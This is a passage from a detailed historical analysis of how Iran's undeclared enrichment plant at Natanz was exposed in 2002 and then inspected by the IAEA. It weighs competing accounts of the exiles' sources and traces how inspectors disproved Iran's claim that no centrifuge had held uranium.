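The main source for the claim that a foreign government supplied the information is Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah. He spoke to Connie Bruck, whose article appeared in the New Yorker in March 2006. As Porter quotes the exchange, Ahy said that the detailed information on Natanz came from "a friendly government" and had reached "more than one opposition group, not only the mujahideen". When Bruck asked whether he meant Israel, he smiled. He said that the government did not want to be the public source and that it was "better to come from an opposition group".

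Ahy was not neutral, since Pahlavi's followers and the MEK both want to lead the opposition to the Islamic Republic, and his story denied the MEK credit for its proudest achievement. He also declined to name the government. But other people could confirm or deny his claim, because members of any other group that received the information would know about it. He may even have been hinting that his own circle received it, which would make him a direct witness. He almost certainly did not mean that the friendly government was the United States, because he spoke of how the information would have been received if that government had given it to the United States publicly.

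Bruck also reported that Israel had dealt with the MEK since the late 1990s and had helped it broadcast from Paris into Iran. An Israeli diplomat told her that the group had been "useful" but would not elaborate. Such a relationship makes a tip feasible but does not show that Israel gave one.

The passages Porter quotes from two Israeli books, which are often cited as confirmation, confirm less than he suggests. "Very senior" Israeli intelligence officials told Yossi Melman and Meir Javedanfar, who published a book on Iran's nuclear programme in 2007, that Israel knew about Natanz a year before the press conference but kept quiet to protect its sources. The officials said this in late 2006. Porter takes it as a sign that the MEK got its data from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but in the words he quotes, the officials claimed only that Israel knew. Their stated reason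 for silence is slight evidence against his reading, because a service worried about its informants would hesitate to give their information to a group planning a press conference, unless it first removed whatever could identify them.

The other book, by Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal, is a popular history of the Mossad that first appeared in Hebrew in 2010. Porter discusses it in a Middle East Eye opinion article, *Guess who credits the Mossad with producing the 'laptop documents?'*. Bar-Zohar and Mishal wrote that the CIA "appeared to believe" that the Mossad and Britain's MI6 were feeding intelligence to the MEK. They then wrote, citing "Israeli sources," that a "watchful Mossad officer" had discovered the centrifuge plant at Natanz. Porter reads the second statement as confirming the first, but the officer could have discovered the plant without anyone telling the MEK.

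Porter thinks, perhaps rightly, that the pair presented the claim as an American suspicion to get it past Israel's military censors. When Porter asked about their sources, Bar-Zohar's research assistant replied that they "could not be mentioned and cannot be discussed". Ronen Bergman, a rival Israeli journalist, has accused Bar-Zohar of plagiarising much of the book from Bergman's own articles, although Porter believes the material on the MEK was new.

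Porter argues more broadly that the MEK regularly passed on Israeli material. His chief example is the "laptop documents", a thousand pages on alleged Iranian weapons work that the United States began to cite in 2004. A German official told him that they "came from the Iranian resistance organisation", while unnamed US intelligence officials told other journalists that they did not. If the MEK did deliver them for someone else, that would show it was willing to release material for a party that wanted to hide its role. This would make a similar arrangement in 2002 more plausible, but would not prove that there was one.

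### A leak of American information

Lewis proposed that the information took a different route. In his reconstruction, the United States watched Iran dig two enormous holes near Natanz and reported them to the IAEA, and at about the same time "someone leaked that information" to the NCRI, which announced it second-hand and got details wrong. He acknowledged that the matter would stay uncertain until governments declassified their files.

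Two things suggest that someone passed the information to the exiles. First, it was circulating in the summer of 2002, after the IAEA in Vienna had received it, so more people than before could have passed it on. Second, the exiles presented as newly discovered the same two sites whose coordinates the IAEA had just received. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sites were very large construction projects, and anyone looking hard for secret nuclear work in Iran might have found both.

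Lewis offers no witness to the leak itself. Hibbs, Tenet and Newsweek's officials all discuss what Washington knew or told the IAEA, but in the passages quoted, none of them describes anyone passing information to the exiles. Lewis's "someone" could have been an American official, an employee in Vienna or an allied government that Washington had shown its findings. If it was an ally, his account begins to overlap with the Israeli one.

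Neither the leak nor the Israeli tip easily explains why the exiles spoke of fuel production at Natanz rather than enrichment. Hibbs's officials suspected enrichment there, and Bar-Zohar and Mishal's sources claimed to have discovered a centrifuge plant. A government that wanted to raise the alarm would surely have wanted the announcement to include the word "enrichment". The supplier may have held the word back to hide how much it knew, or the exiles may have garbled what they heard. Porter supposes that the Mossad was only guessing at the site's purpose. Any of these is possible, but each is an extra assumption, and none is needed if the exiles relied on people in the neighbourhood.

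### Claims made since 2025

The Israeli account has gained support since the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. That August, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica published an article on the Mossad's operations in Iran after interviewing ten anonymous current and former Israeli intelligence officials. According to the article, the Mossad discovered the plant near Natanz in 2000 and "tipped off an Iranian dissident group", which went public two years later.

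This is the most direct statement of the tip in any of these sources, but it is thinly supported. The article attributes it to no particular official and provides no document. One of the two reporters, Yossi Melman, had co-written the 2007 book, so the article and the book may draw on some of the same people. In 2006 Israeli officials claimed a year's head start, while the newer version implies about two. The two versions are compatible, since a service that found the site in 2000 also knew of it in 2001, but the longer head start in the later account is grounds for some suspicion. If Jafarzadeh was right that building began in 2000, the Mossad would have had to identify an enrichment plant when little more than earthworks was visible.

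Other publications soon repeated the claim, including the news digest Daily Alert that same month, but the repetition adds no evidence. The idea had already circulated for years. In a 2011 timeline, The Christian Science Monitor wrote that it was "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence had given the MEK its evidence, but named no source for the belief.

Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, argued for the Israeli account in two opinion pieces after the war. In Middle East Forum's *Iran’s Mojahedin-e Khalq Organization Is Now Irrelevant. Will It Disband?*, he wrote that Israeli or Saudi intelligence could have used the MEK to publish findings without being identified as the source. He thought this more likely now that the war had shown how deeply Israel had penetrated Iran. But Israel's reach in Iran in 2025 is weak evidence of its reach there in 2002, or of whom it shared information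 with then.

In Middle East Forum's *The Incredible Disappearing Mujahidin al-Khalq*, Rubin recalls that he and his Pentagon colleagues intercepted several fraudulent documents that MEK representatives were offering around Washington. He also describes a supposed Iranian defector whom the MEK introduced to an American television programme in 2000, who turned out to be several inches too short to be the man he claimed to be. These episodes are a reason to discount the MEK's word about its sources, but they do not identify anyone else as the source for Natanz.

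Tehran Times, an Iranian daily, has reported that Israel "confirmed" funding the MEK, citing an item in The Times of Israel. That newspaper publishes outside contributors' opinions as well as its own reporting, and neither is a statement by the Israeli government unless it quotes an official. The allegation is also much older than the headline suggests. The Jewish Press' *US Officials Confirm that Israel Behind Iranian Assassinations* relays an NBC News report in which unnamed American officials, discussing the killing of nuclear scientists, said that the Mossad financed, trained and armed the group. An aide to Iran's supreme leader made a similar accusation in the same report.

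Arab News, however, quotes an on-the-record denial by Moshe Yaalon, then Israel's vice prime minister. When reporters asked whether Israel backed the MEK's campaign, he answered "No" and added, "We don't consider it an asset". His denial is weak evidence too, because he also said that Israel was not interfering in Iran's internal affairs, and ProPublica's Israeli sources have since described killing at least four scientists in Iran between 2010 and 2012. In any case, money or weapons given years later would not show who told the exiles about Natanz in 2002.

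### Which accounts can be true together

Most of the accounts conflict less than their presentation suggests. The United States could have suspected both sites by early 2002 and briefed the IAEA that June. Israel could have known even earlier and been one of the "other sources" behind the American reports, in which case the two countries did not discover the sites independently. Neither possibility rules out MEK members having walked around near Natanz with cameras. Rowhani, who had no wish to flatter any of them, described foreign spies, satellites and the MEK all at work on the same site.

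The accounts conflict mainly over what first led the exiles to Natanz. The possibility that a foreign government gave the MEK a location and the group's own people then gathered local detail explains more of the evidence than any single source does. It fits both Ahy's remark and Rowhani's. It can also explain the most recent item in Jafarzadeh's statement, the former prime minister's tour in early August 2002. A tip from 2000 or 2001 could not have included that visit, so if it took place, the exiles must also have had newer information. The information about front companies is more ambiguous, because either a foreign service tracking Iran's purchases or a local informant could have come across Kala-Electric.

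The MEK therefore seems somewhat more likely to have received a foreign tip and checked it locally than to have found the sites unaided, and Israel seems a more likely source of the tip than the United States. Both judgements are uncertain because the case for a tip depends on Ahy, a rival exile who would not name the government, and on Israeli intelligence veterans who had an interest in claiming credit. If Ahy was repeating gossip, almost all the remaining evidence comes from anonymous officials speaking years later.

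Records that could settle the matter probably exist. The most useful would be the MEK's own file on Natanz, with dated reports and photographs from inside Iran. Photographs from before August 2002 would show that the group had collected information itself, but only the file's earliest entries would show whether a message from abroad had prompted it to do so. A dated Mossad record of a handover, compared with the date of the MEK's first visit, would also answer the question. Evidence of a leak could be in any American inquiry into how the information got out, and in the IAEA's log of when it received the coordinates and who saw them. Iran's interrogation files on the "one or two employees" might reveal which country they worked for. The easiest test would be to ask members of other opposition groups whether they had received the same information, as Ahy said they had.

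## From press conference to first inspection, August 2002 to February 2003

Regardless of who supplied the exiles' information, their press conference gave the IAEA something it could ask Iran about openly. The first inspectors entered Natanz on 21 February 2003, 191 days after Jafarzadeh spoke. Iran had agreed to a visit in September 2002, but the Agency then waited more than 140 days for Iran to allow it.

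### The question in September

At the annual General Conference of IAEA member states in September 2002, Aghazadeh, a vice president of Iran and its atomic energy chief, announced a plan for nuclear power plants with a total capacity of 6,000 megawatts within two decades. That is about six times the capacity of the reactor at Bushehr. He added that a project of this size also required early planning for the fuel cycle.

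ElBaradei met Aghazadeh during the conference and asked whether Iran was building the two facilities described in the press. According to the IAEA, Aghazadeh gave "some information" about Iran's plans for its fuel cycle. He also agreed that ElBaradei could visit both sites later that year with safeguards experts.

In September 2002, Iran seems to have acknowledged that it was building new facilities without saying what they were. According to the IAEA's press statement that December, Iran had said only that it was building new fuel cycle facilities, and the Agency later reported that Iran first declared the two enrichment plants during the February 2003 visit. The Wisconsin Project, however, writes that Iran officially informed the IAEA of the Natanz facility in September, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA ‘Taken Aback’ By Speed Of Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2003) gives a similar account.

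ElBaradei's own statements confuse the chronology. In *The Nuclear Arms Control Regime Is Being Challenged*, ElBaradei (2003) told the Board in March that information about the facilities "came to our knowledge last September", omitting the American briefing he had earlier placed around June. He may have been referring to Aghazadeh's reply, or he may have preferred not to mention a member state's intelligence in a public speech. Either way, the remark is poor evidence that the Agency first heard of the sites in September.

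### Two postponements

The IAEA first scheduled the visit for October 2002. It later told the Board that the visit had been delayed, but gave no reason. The next date was in December, but Iran asked for a delay. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that Tehran did not explain its request. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that ElBaradei had been due in Iran that week and was scheduled to meet President Khatami.

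The inspections in Iraq are an obvious possible cause of the delays. IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002 after a four-year absence, and the United States was preparing to invade. The Board was also spending time on North Korea, holding two special sessions between November and March. The night before ElBaradei reported to the Board about Iran, the US government advised him to pull his inspectors out of Baghdad.

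Iran put ElBaradei off in December, when inspections in Iraq had already resumed and he was still willing to travel, so Iraq does not explain that postponement. Iraq could explain the October postponement, because the Agency was presumably preparing to return there then, but this is only a guess.

The delay gave Iran time to present the enrichment plant at Natanz to the public as a national project before ElBaradei saw it. On 9 February 2003, twelve days before the inspectors arrived, Khatami acknowledged the plant in a long television speech about Iran's plans to make its own reactor fuel. The delay also gave Iran time for undeclared experiments in enriching uranium with lasers. Iran admitted a year later that it had run these at a site called Lashkar Ab'ad between October 2002 and early 2003.

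### The satellite pictures

While the IAEA waited, the Institute for Science and International Security looked for the sites in satellite imagery. Anyone buying a satellite image has to specify a place, and Jafarzadeh had given usable directions. For Natanz he had named a road, a distance from Kashan and the village opposite, and for Arak a district and a river. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that they used the exiles' information to locate both sites and then bought images from DigitalGlobe, a commercial satellite company. They did not describe the search, but directions like these would have narrowed it to a few kilometres of roadside and riverbank.

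They published their findings on 12 December 2002. Arak was the easier site to identify because heavy water plants look distinctive. They recognised it from the photograph and pointed readers to satellite and ground-level pictures of other heavy water plants for comparison.

Albright and Hinderstein first judged from the image and "other sources" that Natanz was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant and "possibly" held an enrichment plant. They then judged from the buildings that, if it was an enrichment plant, it most likely used gas centrifuges. They added that it did not appear to be operating.

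The conclusion that Natanz was for enrichment rather than fuel fabrication was the alarming one, and it depended on unnamed sources. Albright and Hinderstein mentioned "confidential sources" at the head of their report but did not indicate who they were or what they had supplied. By then, American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, and some staff in Vienna had seen part of their findings. If the sources came from either group, the institute's assessment partly repeated the American one, and the two do not count as independent findings. The identification of the Arak plant depends less on such sources, since any trained analyst could repeat it from the same image.

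CNN reported on the pictures the same day. On 13 December Boucher told reporters that a plant like the one at Natanz could produce highly enriched uranium for weapons, and that the United States would wait for the IAEA's visit and report before deciding what to do. The next day Iran's foreign minister, Kamal Kharazi, replied that the country's nuclear work was for generating electricity.

Aghazadeh had agreed to a visit to Natanz and Arak three months before the photographs appeared, so they did not cause the visit. Albright and Hinderstein had bought the images. Digges (2003), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, wrongly reported that ElBaradei asked to see Natanz after the photographs came out and that the Pentagon had released them.

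### What the IAEA could do with outside information

The IAEA had three ways to follow up a claim like the exiles'. It could ask Iran for an explanation, ask Iran to let inspectors in voluntarily, or demand a special inspection under the safeguards agreement.

The Agency needs very little justification to ask a government about a press report, and it can do so without vouching for whoever made the claim. That was convenient when the claim came from a group on the American list of terrorist organisations. The weakness of asking is that the government decides how much to answer, as Aghazadeh showed.

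A voluntary visit gives inspectors access, but on the government's terms. The IAEA later called these "transparency visits". Lashkar Ab'ad shows how they can fail. According to the Wisconsin Project, the NCRI named it as an enrichment site on 27 May 2003. The Agency asked Iran about the site that month, citing open sources. The IAEA reports that Iran turned down a visit in July and allowed one on 12 August, when inspectors found lasers but no sign of enrichment. In October Iran admitted that it had set up a pilot laser enrichment plant there in 2000 and had dismantled the equipment in May 2003, about three months before the inspectors arrived.

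This case also counts in the exiles' favour, as a partial exception to the poor record of their claims after 2002. It is only partial because they also named another site nearby, Ramandeh, where inspectors found mainly agricultural research.

Iran had razed the buildings at Lavisan-Shian, a former defence ministry site in Tehran, before inspectors arrived in June 2004. The inspectors' soil and vegetation samples contained no evidence of nuclear material, but the IAEA warned that it would have been very hard to detect after the demolition.

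A special inspection has legal force that a voluntary visit lacks, but Iran could still have refused entry, leaving the Agency to take the dispute further. The Agency also needed to show that the information Iran provided was inadequate for the Agency's work, which centred on nuclear material. In a 2004 report on Iran, the Agency acknowledged that its authority to pursue possible weapons work was limited "absent some nexus to nuclear material".

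This made it awkward to demand a special inspection of Natanz in September 2002. The IAEA had the location of a large building site and some reason to think it would become an enrichment plant, but no evidence that any uranium had arrived. The case for inspecting Arak was weaker still, since a heavy water plant never holds uranium. Aghazadeh had also just agreed to a visit, so demanding a special inspection would have meant accusing Iran on thin evidence to obtain something it had already promised.

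The case for a demand was stronger in December, after Iran had postponed the visit. ElBaradei could have argued that a state which kept putting off a visit was not giving the Agency adequate information. But this probably would not have got inspectors in before February, because Iran could have contested the demand before the Board. The Board's experience with North Korea that winter was discouraging. On 12 February 2003 it reported North Korea to the Security Council for further non-compliance, and by mid-March ElBaradei had received no answer to the letter he sent with the resolution. North Korea was a much harder case than Iran, which still wanted to be seen as a member in good standing, so a polite request to Iran had a fair chance of working.

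Officials in Vienna were also cautious because they feared finding empty halls at Natanz. In the passage from Hibbs that Arms Control Wonk quotes, one official called the trip a political risk for ElBaradei and asked, "What will he or can he say to the world" afterwards? An empty hall would neither incriminate Iran nor clear it. Iran could cite the visit as proof of openness, and the Agency would have used its best opportunity to go in.

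Another official told Hibbs that the Agency wanted to reassert its right to return to Natanz, since the plant seemed years from operating. Under the old rule on design information, Iran could have kept inspectors out until six months before uranium arrived. ElBaradei would have looked worse finding a bare building after demanding a special inspection than finding one as a guest.

### Inside Natanz

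Aghazadeh told ElBaradei that workers had installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in the pilot plant and would install the rest by the end of the year. The pilot plant would begin with tests of single machines in June. The commercial plant next to it was to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges and would start receiving them in early 2005 if the pilot plant tests confirmed the design.

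These figures surprised almost everyone outside Iran. Just before the visit, the Institute for Science and International Security still thought the plant was several years from completion. ElBaradei told the Board in March that the pilot plant was "nearly ready for operation".

A US State Department official gave different numbers, telling the Arms Control Association in March that ElBaradei had seen about 164 centrifuges operating in a cascade, with parts for about 1,000 more meant for the larger plant. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the IAEA's reports. A casing is only the outer shell in which a centrifuge's rotor spins, so a hundred casings do not amount to a hundred working machines. Iran was still completing a 164-machine cascade at Natanz in October 2003, eight months after the visit. The official probably mistook the cascade's planned size for the number of machines installed.

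Digges reports that intelligence officials gave the New York Times a rule of thumb that 1,000 centrifuges of this type could make enough material for one bomb a year. At that rate, the pilot plant could have produced enough for one bomb a year and the main plant enough for about fifty. The estimate was rough because outsiders did not yet know how well the machines worked. The Wisconsin Project cites a press report that the IAEA thought each centrifuge might be twice as productive as Iran's figures indicated.

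The IAEA dated ElBaradei's visit to 21 and 22 February in its June 2003 report, but to 20 and 21 February in November. The June report is almost certainly right about Natanz. UN News' *In Iran, IAEA chief sees uranium enrichment facility under construction* (2003), dated 21 February, reports that ElBaradei began his trip at the site that day, and Digges also puts the tour on the Friday, which was the 21st. The November dates may be a mistake, or may include his arrival.

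ElBaradei had planned to visit Arak but left Iran on the Saturday, a day early, without seeing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Pledges Transparency in Its Nuclear Development*. An IAEA spokeswoman said two inspectors stayed behind to look at Arak's heavy water plant and a facility at Isfahan.

Iran did give him one firm commitment, accepting the rule on early notice of new facilities, which it had resisted for a decade. It promised only to actively consider the Additional Protocol. In an interview with Le Monde on 13 March, Aghazadeh said that Iran would not conclude a protocol unless the United States lifted its economic sanctions.

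At a press conference in the week before the visit, the NCRI said that Iran was researching and testing centrifuges at the company Jafarzadeh had called Kala-Electric. Iran said publicly that the company made watches. When the IAEA's safeguards chief raised open-source reports about the workshop during the February talks, Iranian officials admitted that it had made centrifuge components. They declined a request to visit it and take samples, saying that only an Additional Protocol would oblige them to agree.

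### Whether the secrecy was a breach

Iran had concealed both sites, but whether this broke its safeguards agreement is much less clear. In December 2002, Boucher complained that every other state had agreed to provide design information at least 180 days before construction began. This was true and embarrassing for Iran, but the rule did not bind Iran because it had not accepted it.

Iran had no duty to declare the heavy water plant at Arak. For Natanz, the old rule required Iran to submit design information at least 180 days before uranium arrived. Iran put the first UF6 into a centrifuge at the pilot plant there on 25 June 2003, so the deadline fell no later than 27 December 2002.

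| Date | Event | Days before the first uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2002 | Deadline for design information under the old rule | 180 |
| 21 February 2003 | Iran declares both enrichment plants | 124 |
| 26 February 2003 | Iran accepts the new rule on early notice | 119 |
| May 2003 | Iran provides preliminary design information | 25 to 55 |
| 25 June 2003 | First UF6 enters a centrifuge | 0 |

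On a plain reading, Iran was late. Even if the spoken declaration in February counted as design information, it came 56 days after the deadline. Iran could have met the 180-day requirement by holding back the uranium until 20 August 2003, counting from the declaration, or until late October at the earliest, counting from the design information in May.

Iran had a reasonable defence, though. The old rule's deadline was counted back from the arrival of uranium, and none had arrived when Iran gave up that rule on 26 February, so the deadline had arguably never taken effect. The new rule required preliminary information as soon as a state decided to build, which was impossible for a plant already near completion. On a strict reading, Iran might still be at fault for taking more than two months to submit the information after accepting the new rule.

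The IAEA did not treat the matter as a breach. In June 2003 it listed five failures by Iran to meet its obligations, and Natanz was not among them. Neither the failures it added that November nor the consolidated list it drew up a year later included Natanz or the Arak plant.

On 19 June 2003 the Board encouraged Iran not to put nuclear material into the pilot plant while questions remained open, and the IAEA published this as a request for a "confidence-building measure". The Board would hardly have asked for this as a goodwill gesture if it had thought that the safeguards agreement still barred uranium from the plant. Iran introduced the material six days later. The Agency reported this in August and noted in the same paragraph that Iran was cooperating with safeguards at the plant.

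The Agency was probably lenient partly because the 180-day notice had largely served its purpose, which is to let inspectors prepare before material arrives. Between March and early June, inspectors visited Natanz three times, took environmental samples while it was supposedly still free of uranium, and gave Iran a plan for safeguarding the plant. By then the Agency also had more serious complaints, and arguing over a superseded deadline would have added little.

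Iran's worst conduct over Natanz may have been its failure to correct a statement it made to the IAEA in 2000. That July it submitted design information for the conversion plant at Esfahan, stating that the UF6 made there would be enriched abroad. According to the IAEA's 2004 report, Iran began building Natanz in 2001. (Jafarzadeh had put the start in 2000. If the IAEA's date is right, ProPublica's account that the Mossad discovered the plant in 2000 is harder to believe, because construction had not begun.) The statement may have been true when Iran made it, but Iran left it uncorrected until after it had declared Natanz in February 2003. The IAEA did not list this as a failure.

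The five failures that the IAEA listed in June 2003 all stemmed from a shipment of natural uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 and never reported. The exiles had not mentioned the shipment in August 2002.

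## How inspectors disproved Iran's first account

In February 2003 Iranian officials said that their centrifuge programme was Iran's own work, begun in 1997 and based on scientific publications, patents and computer modelling. They also said that no centrifuge in Iran had ever held nuclear material, because engineers had tested the rotors, the spinning tubes inside the machines, without uranium. Iran had withdrawn both claims by the end of October.

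The claim about uranium mattered more legally. Iran's safeguards agreement did not forbid it from building centrifuges or buying designs for them, or require it to declare the workshops that made the parts. But if anyone fed UF6 into a centrifuge, Iran had to report what it had done with the uranium and where.

### The 1991 shipment

The first evidence against Iran came from a foreign government, not from the exiles. The supplier state that the IAEA had been questioning confirmed that it had exported natural uranium to Iran in 1991, and in February Iran acknowledged receiving it. The IAEA listed about 1,000 kilograms of UF6, 400 of uranium tetrafluoride (UF4) and 400 of uranium dioxide (UO2). UF4 is a solid that can be made into UF6 or uranium metal, and UO2 is the usual reactor fuel material. Iran kept the shipment at Tehran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, which it had never declared.

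In a letter of 26 February, Iran argued that it had not needed to report the shipment because the total came to less than one effective kilogram, a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. This total includes only the uranium in each compound, not the fluorine or oxygen.

| Compound | Weight imported | Share that is uranium | Uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF6 | 1,000 kg | 67.6% | 676 kg |
| UF4 | 400 kg | 75.8% | 303 kg |
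| UO2 | 400 kg | 88.1% | 353 kg |
| Total | 1,800 kg | | 1,332 kg |

The safeguards agreement published by the IAEA counts each kilogram of natural uranium as 0.0001 effective kilograms, so the 1,332-kilogram shipment came to about 0.13 effective kilograms, which matches the Agency's figure. Iran was right that this was well below the threshold.

But the threshold governs only advance notice, and the IAEA replied that Iran still had to report the import itself, whatever its size. Under Iran's reading, a state could have imported almost ten tonnes of natural uranium from a single supplier every quarter without reporting it, because the agreement adds together shipments from the same state only if they arrive within three months of each other.

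The shipment was too small to make a bomb. A table on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website lists the "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount a state would need for a first weapon, as 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. All the uranium Iran imported in 1991 contained between nine and ten kilograms of uranium-235, so even extracting every atom would not have yielded enough. The shipment was still valuable for experiments, because with a tonne of UF6 in a laboratory that inspectors didn't know about, Iran could test centrifuges for years.

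A good-faith misreading of the reporting rule, though conceivable, would not explain what Iranian officials said next about the UF6.

### A cylinder that weighed too little

The UF6 had arrived in one large cylinder and two small ones. Iranian officials showed the cylinders to the Agency in February and said that nobody had processed any of the UF6, including in a centrifuge. When inspectors returned in March to verify the cylinders, they noticed that one of the small ones was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran then said that 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves on both small cylinders.

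The missing UF6 was about 0.2% of the shipment and contained only about nine grams of uranium-235. Inspectors could detect the discrepancy because Iran had just declared a weight for each cylinder, which they could compare with the scale reading.

Iranian officials added details as the questions continued. In April they said that staff had noticed the leaks only a year before. By August, according to the IAEA, they were blaming mechanical failure of the valves and storage in a place where summer temperatures reached 55°C. The Agency challenged this explanation on technical grounds but did not give its reasoning in its reports. The explanation had some plausibility, since UF6 turns directly from solid to gas at about 56°C under normal pressure.

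Weighing could show that UF6 was missing but not where it had gone. In a letter of 21 October, Iran acknowledged "a limited number of tests" with UF6 at the Kalaye Electric workshop. In meetings over the following days, its officials confirmed that the tests had used the missing 1.9 kilograms. The IAEA wrote that the Iranian authorities had earlier tried to conceal this with the story about the valves.

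One set of samples seemed to support the false story. In August inspectors had wiped surfaces in the room where Iran said the small cylinders had stood, under the roof of the Tehran research reactor building. The IAEA reported in February 2004 that the samples contained particles of UF6, although it still found the leak "not technically credible". After Iran admitted using the gas elsewhere, it needed another explanation for the contamination. It suggested that other bottles had leaked in the room, filled with UF6 that Iranian chemists had made in the early 1990s. The IAEA did not find this plausible either, and in November 2004 it said it could go no further without new information.

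### What the centrifuge experts concluded

The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's Report on Iran* (2003) traces the Agency's suspicion that Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium to the February visit to Natanz, when ElBaradei's party saw how far the plant had advanced. In April the Agency proposed sending specialists to work out how Iran could have made so much progress without using nuclear material, and a team of centrifuge experts held talks in Iran from 7 to 11 June.

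To design a cascade, an engineer needs to know each centrifuge's enrichment factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 in its product to uranium-235 in its feed, and how much separation the machine performs. The experts asked Iran about both numbers, which are normally measured by running UF6 through a centrifuge. Iranian officials said they had taken the enrichment factor from original centrifuge drawings, not from experiments. That answer conflicted with Iran's account of a programme built on published literature, because it implied that Iran had somebody else's design. The experts asked to see the drawings. In August Iran produced redrawn copies, which included a layout for 164 machines, but it showed the originals only in early October.

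The experts concluded that the machines at Natanz were recognisably an early European design. They also concluded that nobody could have developed the technology to the level seen there from open sources and computer simulations alone, without testing the process with UF6. The IAEA sent these conclusions to Iran on 24 June.

Recognising a design is fairly ordinary technical work that another specialist can check against drawings. The experts' judgement that Iran could not have done the work without tests was harder to check. It relied on the experience of the few countries that had built centrifuges, so Iran could have replied that its engineers were unusually good. It also did not include a date, place or quantity for the tests.

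In July Iranian officials said they weren't ready to discuss the findings. Between 9 and 12 August they told the Agency that Iran had decided to launch the programme in 1985, twelve years earlier than it had previously said, had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and had bought parts abroad. But they still insisted that nobody had put UF6 into a centrifuge.

The experts had ruled out progress "based solely on" open sources and simulations, but Iran was now admitting to a third source, foreign drawings and components. Read strictly, their finding no longer applied to Iran's account, whether or not Iran had revised it for that reason. But according to the IAEA, the experts still thought Iran's denial was inconsistent with other countries' experience, and still could not see how the machines at Natanz had reached their current state without laboratory tests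 using UF6.

Iran conceded in October that it had tested a centrifuge with xenon, an inert gas, in 1998 and had run several series of tests with UF6 between 1999 and 2002. The last series enriched uranium to 1.2% uranium-235, well short of reactor fuel but enough to show that the machines worked. Iranian officials had earlier given conflicting accounts of the inert-gas tests. In February they described rotor tests both with and without inert gas, but in August they denied any tests with it.

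Agency specialists had made a similar judgement about the uranium conversion plant at Esfahan. Iran said it had designed the plant without testing the most difficult chemical steps, and the specialists answered that engineers normally test a process on a small scale before they build a commercial plant. Iran later admitted that it had run such experiments. But after reading the foreign supplier's documents in 2004, the specialists found it credible that Iran had built the plant essentially from those documents, which suggested that the experiments had contributed less than their general scepticism had implied.

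### Kalaye Electric

The experts could not say where the tests had taken place, but the exiles had already pointed to a likely site. In August 2002 Jafarzadeh had given only an office address for the company he called Kala-Electric. On 20 February 2003, the day before ElBaradei reached Natanz, Soona Samsami of the NCRI described a second address to reporters in Washington. *Iran / Nuclear*, a Voice of America report (Baragona, 2003), quotes her as saying that this address "has been registered as a watch making factory".

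Iran Watch's *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects* contains the exiles' own text. It says that "testing for centrifuge systems is taking place" at a site called Ab-Ali, under cover of the company, and that the site had two research workshops next to it and two warehouses, "450 meters long each". A workshop that long would be enormous, so the intended figure may have been 450 square metres.

Reporters placed the site near the town of Ab-Ali, which Reuters put about 30 kilometres east of Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) quotes more exact directions from the exiles, who placed it at kilometre 2.5 of the Ab-Ali highway, next to a company called Chemi Daroo. The workshop that inspectors eventually sampled was in Tehran, which fits a spot near the start of the highway much better than a town 30 kilometres away. The exiles seem to have had the right place, and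 the reporters probably mistook the road's name for the town's.

This tip was better than the one in August 2002 because it named an activity as well as a company. It was still only an allegation. Iran said the company made watches and some centrifuge parts, and nothing the exiles published could prove otherwise.

The Agency needed almost six months to get permission to take samples at the workshop. Iran turned down the first request in February. In March it let inspectors into part of the site, but one building was closed, and officials said that it was a store and that no keys were available. In May Iran opened the whole workshop but did not allow samples. In June the Board took note of ElBaradei's call for sampling, and in July Iran refused again. Iran agreed to sampling during the visit of 9 to 12 August.

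The IAEA reported that by then part of the premises had undergone "considerable modification" since March, and Iranian officials said they were turning the store into a laboratory. The IAEA warned at once that the work might spoil the samples. In its November 2004 review, it described the renovation as an attempt to prevent inspectors from detecting the use of nuclear material.

Iran's argument that only an Additional Protocol would oblige it to let inspectors into the workshop was circular. This was correct if the workshop had only made centrifuge parts. But if Iran had separated uranium isotopes there, the workshop was a facility under the safeguards agreement, and Iran should have declared it. To tell which was true, inspectors had to find out whether UF6 had ever been there, and they could not do that without going in.

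It is unclear whether the equipment was still in place when Iran first refused inspectors entry. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had dismantled the test facility at the end of 2002. Three months later it reported that Iran had dismantled the equipment in the spring of 2003 and hidden it at Pars Trash, a subsidiary of Kalaye Electric in Tehran. If the later date is right, inspectors might have seen the centrifuges in place had they been let in in February 2003. ISIS mentions a press report that American satellite images showed equipment leaving the site after the exiles had named it. The exiles' announcement may therefore have prompted Iran to clear the site, but the IAEA raised the workshop with Iranian officials within days, so Iran would soon have been warned anyway.

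In early October, Iranian officials again tried to conceal the centrifuges from the workshop, telling inspectors that all of them had been scrapped. But inspectors examined them at Natanz on 30 and 31 October. The Arms Control Association notes that it is unclear how the Agency learned they still existed.

### How particle analysis works

The August samples from Kalaye Electric provided physical evidence against Iran's first account, which the exiles could not. Centrifuge equipment always loses a little uranium hexafluoride gas, for instance when workers open a pipe or disconnect a machine. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form solid specks about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle and cling to floors, walls and tools. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with clean cloths, which the Agency sends to a network of laboratories in different countries.

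A speck of that size contains several billion uranium atoms. The laboratory finds the specks that contain uranium, then measures them one at a time in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight and counts them. This gives the share of uranium-235 in each speck, which matches the share in the gas it came from.

Measuring the specks separately matters because an average can hide highly enriched uranium. Suppose a cloth picks up 99 particles of natural uranium and one of equal size with 54% uranium-235. Measured together, they would average about 1.25%, which would suggest only slight enrichment. Separate measurements would reveal the 54% particle and show that highly enriched uranium had been in contact with something in the room.

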